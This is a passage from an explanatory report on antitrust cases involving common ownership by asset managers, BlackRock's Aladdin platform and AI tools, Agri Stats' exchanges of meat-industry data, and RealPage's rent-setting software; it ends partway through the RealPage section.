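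The filing was also openly political. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described it as part of President Trump's mission to "protect coal" and fight "left-wing ideologues". The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, called the government's arguments specious in its *ICI Statement on FTC and DOJ Filing in Texas Case* (2025). It said that managers invest on behalf of clients and do not own the assets.

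### The ruling of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the antitrust claims proceed and dismissed only three counts under state consumer-protection laws. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling establishes that the alleged conduct could be illegal but does not decide whether it happened.

As far as Kernodle knew, no court had decided whether holding shares in several competitors can violate section 7. He found nothing in the law's wording that rules this out. He told the fund industry that its fears were overstated, because the states were challenging how the shares were used, not common ownership alone.

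Kernodle called whether the managers had an agreement "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of one. He reasoned that joining a climate group is a commitment to the public and not necessarily to the other members. But the managers had acted in similar ways, and BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the net-zero initiative on the same day. The managers shared a moral motive, which was to fight climate change, and a financial one, because they had billions of dollars invested in companies that gained from high coal prices. Pressure was also more likely to work if all three applied it.

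Courts treat an agreement among competitors to cut their own output as illegal without further inquiry. Kernodle refused to apply that rule to an agreement among investors to press companies in another industry to cut output, because no court had experience with such an agreement. The states will therefore have to prove that the agreement harmed competition.

The two sides disagree about which year to use as the baseline for coal output. Output rose if it is measured from 2020 instead of 2019, but the states argue that 2020 is a poor baseline because pandemic lockdowns had cut demand for energy. Judge Kernodle left this question for later.

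### The investors' defence

All three managers deny wrongdoing. In September 2025 BlackRock told the court that coal production had fallen because power stations had been buying less coal for years, according to Law360's record of the case, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. This explains the long decline better than it explains 2022, when prices rose, because falling demand alone would have lowered prices as well as output. Prices may have risen without any pressure from investors if demand recovered faster than mines could reopen or rehire. But when the managers asked the court to dismiss the case, they did not argue that the coal companies had been unable to produce more.

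In *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) argue that the states confuse emissions with coal output. A company can reach net zero by paying for offsets while mining as much coal as before, so its rivals can infer little about next year's production from a net-zero pledge. The states assert that coal companies have no realistic way to cut emissions except by mining less coal, but cite no evidence. Hanawalt and Fitch's argument is persuasive about net-zero pledges in general, but weaker against Vanguard's own statement that the Paris targets require less thermal coal.

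Hanawalt and Fitch, who work at a climate-law center at Columbia University, also say the complaint exaggerates what the managers promised. The net-zero initiative listed an immediate end to support for new coal projects as only one of five options.

Their objection about market definition may be harder to answer. The states estimate that thermal coal has a concentration index (HHI) of 522, far below the 1,000 at which a market counts as moderately concentrated under US guidelines. The South Powder River Basin has an index of 2,409, but only three of the nine companies mine there, and the climate pledges do not single it out. The states therefore have to choose between a market that fits the pledges and one where output cuts would more plausibly raise prices. Their case also depends on the managers having acted together, since even BlackRock owns no more than 16 percent of any of the companies.

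Hanawalt and Fitch offer another explanation for the gap between listed and private producers. Listed companies face more pressure from shareholders, regulators and the public, and might hold back production without any agreement among their investors.

There is also a dispute about how much the states must prove. A merger can be illegal because it *may* lessen competition in future. Hanawalt and Fitch argue that a claim against a passive investor should require evidence of what the investor did and what effect it had, and that Kernodle's ruling blurs the line between this standard and the one for mergers. The exemption's wording helps the states somewhat, because an investor can lose the exemption by attempting to lessen competition, even if the attempt fails.

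### What Vanguard agreed to

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. It admitted nothing and said that the deal "allows us to put this distraction behind us", Insurance Journal (2026) reported. It also accepted a set of "passivity commitments", which the Missouri Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) sets out. They cover shares in US public companies held by US funds that Vanguard manages itself, and they expire after five years. Until then, Vanguard may not:

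- direct a company's strategy or operations, or try to;
- urge a company to take any particular step to reduce carbon emissions;
- nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or solicit other shareholders' votes;
- sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to make a company do something;
- belong to organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets, such as Climate Action 100+.

Before or at the start of each meeting, Vanguard must tell the company that its funds do not intend to influence strategy, operations or control. It must also say that its support for directors does not depend on the company acting on anything they discuss, and that it cannot reveal how it will vote.

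Vanguard can still vote against directors, however, and must publish its votes at least four times a year. Managers will know that Vanguard can oppose them even if nobody mentions it at the meeting, so it keeps some leverage. Vanguard also promised to try to let more of its investors choose how their shares are voted, which could reduce that leverage. By June 2027, this choice should be available in funds that hold at least half of the US equity assets covered by the deal.

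The commitments limit Vanguard's influence but barely restrict the information it receives. Vanguard may still meet competing companies and discuss governance, board oversight and the risks that they must disclose by law. No clause restricts what the companies may tell it, or how it may store and combine what it learns. The closest thing to a firewall, a barrier that keeps information in one part of an organisation from reaching another, is a rule that Vanguard's own voting and engagement staff may not discuss meetings or votes on US shares with the Vanguard funds that outside firms manage. Nothing in the settlement would prevent Vanguard from using AI to compare its notes from meetings with rival companies.

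Observers disagree about how much the deal changes in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says most of the commitments restate what asset managers already did and what securities rules already required. In its view, the real change is the ban on joining climate groups, which might violate the right to free speech if a government imposed it. Managers had also been reducing their support for environmental and social shareholder resolutions for years. BlackRock backed more than 40 percent of them in 2021 and less than 2 percent in 2025, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026).

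The settlement may matter more for the evidence it produces. Vanguard must hand over documents about its votes and its meetings with coal companies from 2020 to 2024, search the files of up to eight people and provide up to three witnesses for questioning. The states had no direct evidence of an agreement when Kernodle ruled. The documents and testimony could provide it, and if they don't, the lack of direct evidence could count more heavily against the states' claim.

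### The SEC's warning over ExxonMobil

Securities law has a separate test of whether an investor is passive. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company can report the stake on a short form, Schedule 13G, if it does not intend to influence control of the company. Otherwise it must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. The three managers hold stakes of this size in many large companies, so losing the short form would greatly increase their reporting burden.

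In October 2026 the SEC published a report on the 2021 vote in which the hedge fund Engine No. 1 replaced three ExxonMobil directors with the support of Climate Action 100+, a group Vanguard had never joined. The SEC brought no charges against the three managers but expressed "serious concerns" about the conduct of some fund managers in the group, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). The SEC also warned that belonging to an organisation set up to change control of a particular company could count against an investor's use of the short form.

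Rules about influence can also affect what an investor learns. When the SEC tightened its reading of the short-form rules in February 2025, BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings with companies. In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine meetings were not a problem under that guidance.

### Where the case stands

BlackRock and State Street did not join Vanguard's settlement. In March 2026 they asked the court to remove claims based on what electricity buyers paid, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and a household's bill. The states opposed the request in April, and the two companies replied in May, Law360 reports. If they succeed, the remaining claims could be much smaller, even if the states prove an agreement.

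The politics around the case have also changed. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that BlackRock has largely regained the favour of Texas's Republican leaders, who once blacklisted it over its environmental and social investing. In November 2026 a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won the election for Texas attorney general (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). Johnson could drop or settle Texas's claims, but the other 12 states could continue without Texas.

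## Aladdin and other AI tools at large asset managers

BlackRock sells Aladdin, the software it uses to run its own funds, to other investors, including its competitors. According to *BlackRock's black box* (Henderson and Walker, 2020), Vanguard and State Street, BlackRock's co-defendants in the coal lawsuit, were using it in 2020, as were half of the ten largest insurers. Japan's $1.5 trillion government pension fund and the corporate treasuries of Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet also used it.

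A shareholder learns what a company tells its investors, whereas Aladdin processes a rival investor's positions and trades. Most of this section covers ordinary statistical risk models, because the language-model tools are recent additions.

### From holdings to trades

A client loads its holdings, and Aladdin combines them with data on each security to estimate how the portfolio would respond to market changes. For example, if a pension fund owns $10 billion of bonds that lose about 6 percent of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point, its estimated loss from that rise is about $600 million. A stress test applies several changes at once, such as a jump in rates during a stock-market crash. The figures on a client's dashboard come from BlackRock's own risk models, according to WatersTechnology's *BST Awards 2023* (2023).

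The same software checks a portfolio against its limits, processes trades and produces reports. In September 2026 Adroit Trading Technologies (2026) announced that shared clients would be able to use its trade-execution tools from within Aladdin.

Clients benefit from seeing their whole portfolio in one place. *Why whole-portfolio visibility matters in fast-moving markets*, by Kirby-Tibbits and Schmit, gives the example of an investor who might own data centers through a listed property company, a power utility and a private infrastructure fund, and might not notice how much the portfolio depends on one industry. Kirby-Tibbits and Schmit sell Aladdin for BlackRock, but the problem they describe is familiar.

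### How much money runs on Aladdin

BlackRock last disclosed the total value of assets on Aladdin in February 2017, when it was $20 trillion. A former employee told Henderson and Walker that the company stopped disclosing it because such large sums attracted bad publicity. BlackRock said the total doesn't reflect how clients use the system.

Other figures measure different things. WatersTechnology's *BlackRock's Aladdin*, an undated column that appears to be older, puts the assets Aladdin managed or supported at around $11 trillion. Markets Media's *BlackRock Pushes Aladdin*, from about 2017, gives $18 trillion for more than 85 asset managers, a figure that may leave out insurers and pension funds. In early 2020, Henderson and Walker counted $21.6 trillion from only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients, an amount equal to about 10 percent of the world's stocks and bonds.

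The total value of assets on Aladdin is probably higher now. BlackRock, which uses Aladdin itself, alone managed $14.0 trillion at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year. But clients that use Aladdin still decide what to buy and sell, so BlackRock does not control their assets on the platform. Some clients use it only to measure risk.

### Who can see a client's positions

A fund manager who knew that an insurer was about to sell a large holding of a thinly traded bond could sell first, leaving the insurer with a worse price. Aladdin has to process the insurer's positions to work, but BlackRock's fund managers don't have to see them, so the insurer's protection depends on the firewall between Aladdin and those managers.

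BlackRock's *Form ADV Part 2A* (2026), the regulatory brochure for its US advisory businesses, describes safeguards in general terms, including information barriers between investment teams or business units. Some employees receive nonpublic information about what BlackRock and its clients plan to buy or sell, and "in many cases" they are barred from disclosing it or using it for anyone's benefit. The brochure's passages on Aladdin, affiliates' data and client confidentiality deal mainly with clients who hire BlackRock to invest for them, and do not describe a specific barrier around the positions of Aladdin's software customers. A rival that only rents the software presumably relies on its contract to protect its positions.

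BlackRock's fund managers may use some data from the Aladdin business. In March 2025 BlackRock bought Preqin, which sells data on private markets, for about $3.2 billion and made it part of Aladdin. The brochure says that BlackRock may use certain data from its affiliates for its own research, analytics and marketing, subject to controls such as separation of duties. Preqin sells its data to many customers, so using it is very different from looking at a rival's portfolio. But it shows that the boundary depends on the kind of data as well as on which part of BlackRock holds it.

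Outsiders can check BlackRock's revenue, the clients that identify themselves and the stockholdings that large US investors report each quarter. The quarterly reports reveal little about bonds, though, and most positions on Aladdin are fixed income. The contracts, the access logs and the list of employees who can open a client's portfolio are not public. The brochure states that the SEC has not verified it.

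None of the critics quoted by Henderson and Walker alleges that BlackRock has misused information about a client's positions. BlackRock also has a strong reason not to, because a proven leak would put much of its revenue from technology and subscription services at risk. Those services, mostly Aladdin, brought in $2.0 billion in 2025, about 8 percent of the company's revenue. BlackRock says it does not trade for its own account in ways that could conflict with clients' interests, although its funds could still gain from a rival's data.

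Moving on or off Aladdin can take years, which weakens the threat of losing customers. By 2020 only one big client had publicly left, the Italian fund house Pioneer, after the French asset manager Amundi bought it. Amundi's chief executive, Yves Perrier, said he did not want to depend on a competitor. Customers would also have to discover the misuse before they could leave over it. App Annie had also made its customers a promise about how it would use their data, and it allegedly broke that promise for more than three years.

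BlackRock's shareholdings also give it leverage. It was the largest shareholder in the bank Santander, whose asset-management arm joined Aladdin in 2019. Rivals suspected that such stakes helped BlackRock win customers, but BlackRock denies this.

### When one model warns everyone

The second risk requires no misuse at all. Suppose ten funds each own $10 billion of the same corporate bonds, and each measures its risk as the size of the holding times the bonds' typical daily price movement. That movement is 0.4 percent, so each fund has $40 million at risk, which is also its limit. Then bad news arrives:

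1. The typical movement rises to 0.5 percent, and the shared model tells every fund that it has $50 million at risk.
2. To get back to $40 million, each fund must cut its holding to $8 billion. One fund could probably find buyers for $2 billion of bonds, but all ten are now trying to sell $20 billion.
3. The price falls sharply, which makes the bonds look riskier still.
4. The model sends out another warning, and the funds sell again.

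If each dollar of sales leads to r dollars more, the total is the first round multiplied by 1/(1 − r). The $20 billion becomes $40 billion if r is 0.5, and $100 billion, everything the funds own, if r is 0.8. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that any model of this kind of feedback produces a multiplier of the same form. Sharing a risk model can increase both the first round and r. If the funds used different models, some would get the warning later or not at all, and they might buy what the others were selling.

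There is some evidence for the general mechanism. *Causes and Consequences of Short-Term Institutional Herding* (Gunasingham, 2013) summarises a study of daily trading in German stocks. The study found that institutional investors herd, that much of the herding appears unintentional, and that common risk methods could explain it. The leading candidate was value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. Breaking up Aladdin would not solve this problem, because regulators often recommend or require value at risk, and investors could herd even if each bought its software from a different vendor.

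The German study doesn't show whether Aladdin makes herding worse. A direct test would compare, during several sell-offs, investors who use Aladdin with similar investors who don't. Researchers would need to know who the clients are, when they joined and which functions they use, much of which is private.

Newer work simulates markets in which AI agents trade. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), AI advisers to ordinary savers share one underlying model. Their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next risk check, much as in the example above. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts that adding more agents does not remove the risk from their shared errors. Each company still has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture of models. That study's market has a single asset and simplified trading,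 so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in real markets.

BlackRock replies that Aladdin does not choose investments. Rob Goldstein, its chief operating officer, told Henderson and Walker that the risk tools support portfolio managers rather than replace them, and that clients can choose rival platforms. Aladdin's terms make users solely responsible for their decisions. The WatersTechnology column also questions the herding argument, since Aladdin's size alone doesn't show that its design encourages groupthink.

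The reply is correct about what Aladdin does, but herding doesn't require a recommendation. In the example, the software only reports a number, and each fund's own limit forces the sale. A better defence is that clients enter their own assumptions, set different limits and hold bonds for different reasons. A life insurer that plans to keep a bond until it matures, for instance, can ignore a week of falling prices. How much these differences help is an open question. In January 2020, the Los Angeles County employees' pension fund cited possible "groupthink" as one reason for turning down Aladdin's risk tools.

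To warn clients that too many of them own the same bonds, BlackRock would have to combine their positions, which a strict firewall could prevent. Anonymous totals might be a compromise if they were too coarse to reveal any one client's trades.

### Language models on top of the risk models

By 2025 BlackRock was offering AI assistants for Aladdin and for eFront, the part of Aladdin that handles private investments. The assistants, Aladdin Copilot and eFront Copilot, let users ask questions in ordinary language. In October 2025 the version of Aladdin for financial advisers gained Auto Commentary, which writes a personalised account of a client's portfolio. Morgan Stanley was the first to use it, according to Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)*.

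These tools explain portfolios but do not trade them. They could still make herding a little more likely if thousands of advisers read similar explanations of the same market fall and passed them on to savers. They also make it easier to search large amounts of information, so access controls matter more. An assistant answering questions about one client's holdings must not be able to draw on another client's information. Both concerns are inferences from how such tools work, not reports of actual failures.

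### AI in shareholder voting

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, dropped the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis (Fortune, 2026). Proxy advisers research shareholder votes and recommend how investors should cast them. JPMorgan replaced them with Proxy IQ, an AI system it built itself. The change covers votes at US companies, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. A spokesperson told Banking Dive that JPMorgan expected to finish the switch in the first quarter of 2026.

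*JPMorgan ends proxy advisers*, in Private Banker International, reports that Proxy IQ analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. So the AI advises on votes, and the portfolio managers still have a role.

When two proxy advisers serve much of the industry, they can lead many managers to vote the same way, just as a shared risk model can lead them to make the same trades. An in-house system reduces that risk, unless the other large managers build theirs on the same few language models. An in-house system also gives one common owner a consistent way to vote at thousands of companies, including direct rivals. However, the published accounts describe a tool for analysing proxy data, and none mentions weighing a vote's effect on a company's competitors.

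### Rules for critical technology suppliers

After the 2008 financial crisis, large US asset managers successfully lobbied against being labelled systemically important. They argued that specialist banks, not the managers, hold clients' assets. According to Henderson and Walker, platforms like Aladdin were not a factor in the decision against labelling them.

The EU and UK have since begun to supervise technology suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers companies that provide software, cloud computing or data analytics to financial firms. Three European supervisory authorities oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities first collected the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. In November 2025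 they named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and some specialist financial-technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. BlackRock does not appear to be one of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) that some suppliers left off the list could arguably meet the criteria, though it doesn't single out BlackRock.

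The UK's critical third parties regime grew out of a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee about reliance on a few cloud companies and other suppliers. In July 2026 the Treasury designated units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not BlackRock, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These were the first designations in a rolling programme. Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies.

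Aladdin already comes under some of this oversight indirectly, since BlackRock has been moving it to Microsoft's cloud, according to BlackRock's *The instruments of change*. Designating BlackRock itself would let supervisors test whether Aladdin could recover from a cyberattack or a faulty update. One reason to do so is that the failure of a large portfolio and risk system could cause "serious consumer harm", as the UK's financial regulator warned in January 2020. But the UK regime deals with disruption, and DORA with operational resilience. Even a system that never failed could show a client's positions to the wrong people, or give many investors the same warning about the same bond at the same time.

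## Agri Stats: weekly reports on rival meat processors

Agri Stats, a small data company in Indiana, collected accounts from most large US meat processors and sold them reports comparing each company with the others. In September 2023 the federal government sued, alleging that this exchange of information was illegal, and six states joined the suit. Agri Stats settled in May 2026, less than two weeks before the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

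The government's account of the case involves no AI. Auditors, account managers and sales staff did the work, so the case gives some idea of what pooled nonpublic data makes possible without AI. The data came from companies that made up most of each industry. Subscribers processed over 95 percent of US broiler chicken (chicken raised for meat) from 2007 to 2021, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Agri Stats' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief published by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. They also had at least 84 percent of pork slaughter capacity from 2012 to 2018 and over 80 percent of turkey production from 2007 to 2018.

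### From company accounts to reports

According to the government's complaint, printed with the proposed settlement in the Federal Register (2026), Agri Stats sent a specialist to each new subscriber. The specialist spent two or three weeks matching the company's accounting system to Agri Stats's categories, after which the company could send in data with little effort. The data covered wages, feed costs, bird weights and every sale, including the customer and the price.

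Agri Stats then audited the figures and converted them to common measures, so a processor could compare, for example, its own diced, frozen, bagged chicken breast with the same product from its rivals. It sent the reports back in "books" hundreds of pages long. Weekly sales reports usually appeared on a Thursday and covered the week before, while monthly reports contained data 30 to 60 days old. Many cost and production reports had a separate line for each plant.

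To get the reports, a processor had to submit complete data for all its plants. This requirement and the audits made it hard to lie or withhold figures, both common problems when competitors share information.

Supermarkets, restaurants, farmers and workers could not buy the same reports. When a restaurant group asked to buy them, an Agri Stats employee replied that selling to it would not be prudent, and asked the group to imagine opening a negotiation with the meat company Tyson by quoting profit figures from Agri Stats.

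### How a low ranking can lead to higher prices

One line in a weekly Agri Stats report covered marinated drumsticks in jumbo trays. The processor reading it could see that it had made about 19 percent of the product's national sales and charged the second-lowest price among eight sellers. It could also see the average price, the price in the top quarter of the market, and how much revenue it had given up by charging less than either.

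A seller in seventh place knows that a supermarket that rejects its price increase has only one cheaper supplier to turn to. Without the report, the seller would have to guess, and could lose the customer if it guessed wrong. The most expensive seller could in principle use the ranking to decide to cut its price and win business, but the reports don't show how much extra profit would come from selling more meat at a lower price. Executives at Tyson and the pork company Smithfield testified that they knew of no case in which their companies had used the sales figures to cut a price.

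If only the sellers charging less than the average respond to it, the average rises. Suppose four sellers charge $1.80, $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10, for an average of $1.95. The two cheapest raise their prices to $1.95, and the average becomes $2.00. They then raise their prices to $2.00, and the average becomes $2.025. This continues, with the third seller joining in, until all four charge close to $2.10. If the two most expensive sellers had also cut their prices to $1.95 in the first round, the average would have stayed at $1.95.

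The complaint describes something similar at Tyson, which in January 2010 began giving its sales staff the weekly figures and urging them to show "price courage". Its tray-packed chicken was then selling for 3.8 cents a pound less than the national average. The gap was hard to close because competitors were also raising prices. By May 2012 Tyson had raised its average price for these products by more than 20 percent. The government says costs and supply did not dictate the increases, but the Tyson figures alone cannot show how much of the rise came from the reports.

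Agri Stats also sold advice, which a Smithfield executive summed up as "Just raise your price." Sometimes the same employee advised several competitors.

### Seeing a rival's expansion in advance

A chicken company that plans to expand must first put more breeding chicks on farms, and these take about six months to start laying. Agri Stats reported the number of breeding chicks linked to each plant, so processors could see an expansion coming before the extra chicken reached the shops. For companies avoiding competition, this is even more useful than detecting a price cut quickly. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats figures showed that nobody else was going to.

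Pork processors could use Agri Stats reports to track one another's exports. A Smithfield economist estimated that removing 1 percent of pork from the US market would raise domestic prices by 3 to 5 percent. The industry's domestic revenue would rise by about 2 to 4 percent, which could make it worth exporting some pork at a loss. But this works only if rivals don't replace the exported pork by selling more in the US, and the export reports made it easier to check whether they did.

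### Working out whose figures they were

Agri Stats removed company names from the figures but listed the participating companies and plants at the front of each report. People in the industry could often recognise a plant from an unusual feature of its operations or products. Agri Stats reported many figures to four decimal places, so a reader who had identified a plant in one report could search for the same number in the others and piece together the plant's costs and output.

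At Tyson, employees from several departments did this for pork plants in what they called the "naming process". An employee at the chicken company Mountaire considered it part of her official duties. The government alleges that Agri Stats knew about the practice and did nothing to stop it.

Sometimes Agri Stats staff gave processors price comparisons directly. In 2016 an account manager told Cargill how its ground-turkey prices compared with those of other suppliers at three named grocery chains. For one product at Walmart, Cargill's price was about 20 cents above the other main supplier's.

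Current AI systems could probably match figures across hundreds of pages much faster than Tyson's staff did. If so, removing names would protect companies even less now. This is an inference, and the case includes no example of it.

### The company's defence

Exchanging information with competitors is not automatically illegal in the United States. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2023) that courts judge an exchange under the "rule of reason", which considers its actual effect on competition, so any efficiency gains matter.

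Agri Stats's president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). This is plausible for some of them, since a plant manager who learns that other plants lose fewer birds or use less feed has a reason to find out why. The government accepts that such comparisons can help weaker companies catch up, but says companies may invest less in better methods if rivals can quickly copy them.

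The government said in its brief that Agri Stats had produced no evidence of any actual benefit to competition. Yet the settlement allows the company to keep sharing data on feed recipes, energy use and bird deaths, which suggests that some of the business was harmless or useful. The argument that sharing data improves efficiency is much weaker for a table that ranks companies by their drumstick prices.

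Agri Stats also argued that any harm could have come only from its sales reports. MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026) reports that Judge John Tunheim refused in February 2026 to decide the case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain".

### Estimates of the effect on prices

The government's economist, Marc Rysman, examined how chicken processors changed their prices after receiving a sales report. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low ones rise. Rysman took the products at the two price extremes of each report and followed their prices for one and two months. Processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a low price as to cut a high one. This supports the claim that the reports pushed prices up, but it does not measure how much more buyers paid.

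Rysman could compare pork and turkey prices before and after late 2019, when private lawsuits led Agri Stats to suspend its reporting programmes for both. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when processors stopped participating. Agri Stats also had separate reports on bacon for a time. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after those reports began and fell by about 8.6 percent after they ended.

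These effects are large, but they come from one side's expert, and "up to" means they are the top of a range. The pandemic disrupted the meat trade within months of the 2019 suspension, and companies facing lawsuits might have competed harder even if the reports had continued. The bacon result is useful because it covers the start of the reports as well as their end, though it is unclear why prices fell so much less than they had risen. Because of the settlement, no trial will test Rysman's figures in the government's case.

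In a private lawsuit over turkey, Judge Sunil Harjani of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected claims in July 2026 that five groups of turkey producers broke the law merely by exchanging information through Agri Stats (*In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*, 2026). He let a separate claim, that producers had agreed to restrict supply, go to trial against Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage. Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether producers had restricted output in parallel, and Harjani called the evidence for the supply claim "far from overwhelming", according to Law360's *Butterball 2 More Head For Ill. Turkey Price Fix Trials*.

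### What the settlement changes

The settlement stops Agri Stats from publishing its sales reports, and its account managers may no longer see sales data. It can still report on costs and production, with these limits:

- It may not name the participants, say how many there are or rank them.
- It may publish totals and averages but not figures for a single company or plant, apart from some anonymised data on feed.
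- When a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average must include at least three processors, and none may supply more than 70 percent of the data.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days must have passed since any production decision that it reflects.

Ending the sales reports and plant-level figures is a substantial change. The age rule matters less, because data in the monthly reports was already about 45 days old on average. The rule mainly excludes fresh weekly data. Chicks raised for breeding take about six months to start laying, so processors can still use 90-day-old figures to see an increase in egg supply roughly three months ahead, though the figures now cover only groups of companies.

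The three-company rule can also leave one company exposed. Suppose three processors supply 70, 25 and 5 percent of the data behind a total. The second-largest can subtract its own figure, and 93 percent of what remains belongs to the largest. It would have to guess which company is the largest, but that might be easy in an industry with so few big companies.

Under a ten-year settlement, Agri Stats must pay for a monitor who can inspect its data and interview its staff. The government chooses the monitor and the court appoints them for seven years, though the government can end the term early. Agri Stats will also compensate the states, according to *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

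### Should buyers see the reports too?

Agri Stats must now sell most of its reports to anyone in the United States. It may not charge buyers more than the average price it charges processors with a single plant. If those processors pay an average of $1,500 a month for a book, a supermarket pays at most $18,000 a year. Buyers can try one month first and don't have to contribute data. Agri Stats can still restrict some measures, such as water use, to the companies that supply them.

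The Justice Department argues that equal access removes an unfair advantage in negotiations. A supermarket that knows what it typically costs to produce chicken has a better idea of the lowest price a supplier can accept. Farmers and workers could also compare their pay with industry averages. But without the sales reports, a supermarket will not learn from Agri Stats which products it is overpaying for. It can still buy broader price averages from Express Markets, an Agri Stats subsidiary that has long sold them to anyone. The settlement lets Express Markets keep selling these averages but bars it from comparing them with an individual processor's prices.

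Giving buyers equal access to the reports does not stop processors from using them to watch one another, and the government says in its own filing that even averages can put competition at risk. In Denmark, concrete buyers could read the published prices as easily as sellers could, and prices rose anyway. The Danish figures were more dangerous than averages because they showed what individual producers charged. With Agri Stats, the protection against coordination has to come from limits on how detailed and how recent the data can be, while equal access mainly helps buyers bargain. Equal access might also make processors less willing to submit data that their customers can read, which would shrink the pool.

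### Criticism and court approval

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) calls the settlement a "slap on the wrist". The group, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wanted a public trial and an end to Agri Stats's business. It points out that processors can still publish sensitive information themselves, for example on a website, and Agri Stats can still send consultants to competing companies.

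Both objections have some merit, since a monitor cannot listen to every conversation. But the group is wrong that Agri Stats can keep issuing its sales reports, which the settlement expressly bans. The group also calls the limits on price advice unenforceable, although a court could punish a violation as contempt.

On May 18, 2026, the court ordered Agri Stats to follow the settlement's terms while the judge considers whether to approve them. The public had 60 days from early June to comment. The judge must then decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, a test that gives the government considerable leeway. As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of final approval.

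Agri Stats has also been settling with private plaintiffs. In September a judge approved a settlement with companies that bought pork directly from processors, according to *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers' US pork price-fixing claims* (Vickers, 2026). Agri Stats executives have said they want to restart the pork and turkey reports once the private litigation ends. If they do, the federal settlement's limits will apply to those reports too.

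## RealPage: rent-setting software fed by competing landlords

Agri Stats' customers read its reports and chose their own prices, whereas RealPage, a Texas software company, sells landlords programs that recommend what rent to charge. In August 2024, the federal government and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that its programs used competing landlords' nonpublic data to align their rents. In January 2025, they added six large landlords as defendants, including Greystar, the country's biggest apartment manager. RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that the settlement is not an admission.

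This case involves AI, unlike the coal and Agri Stats cases. RealPage's older program, YieldStar, used statistical forecasts. Its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), launched in 2020 and added machine-learning models that predict how many people will apply for an apartment and how many tenants will renew. RealPage bought a third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), from a competitor in December 2017.

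### From a lease to a recommended rent

The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the government's complaint, which describes how RealPage's rent-setting programs, AIRM and YieldStar, worked. Every night they collected the rents tenants paid after discounts, along with lease lengths, renewals, applications and expected vacancies. Public listings, by contrast, show asking rents for empty apartments but nothing about renewals. The two programs priced about 3 million apartments but could draw on data from more than 16 million, because landlords using other RealPage products had also agreed to share their data.

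According to the complaint, AIRM turned this data into a rent in five steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained the models on millions of leases and applications. It then applied what they had learned to AIRM customers across the country.
2. Each night, the program forecast vacancies and applications for every floor plan in a building, such as its one-bedroom apartments, and checked whether leasing was on track.
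3. If leasing was off track, it recommended a new rent. Even if leasing was on track, it could recommend an increase because rents at comparable buildings had gone up.
4. To decide the size of the change, it estimated how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each possible rent, using competitors' leases as well as the building's own.
5. It then priced each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view. It also charged more for a lease that would end when many other apartments were due to become empty. For landlords who chose a popular setting, this included competitors' apartments.

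The last step could use competitors' data even if the landlord had rejected the recommended rent. LRO's users instead typed in information about competitors each week, after finding it on public websites or sometimes asking the competitors directly.

RealPage says in its published FAQ (quoted in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim 2026) that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents. According to RealPage, the building's own data determines whether the rent should rise or fall, and pooled, anonymised data only helps determine by how much. So both sides agree that other landlords' data affected the size of a rent change, but they disagree about whether it could also trigger one.

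### Features that allegedly favoured higher rents

The government alleges that RealPage added rules, which it called guardrails, that overrode the models' normal recommendations and mostly pushed rents up:

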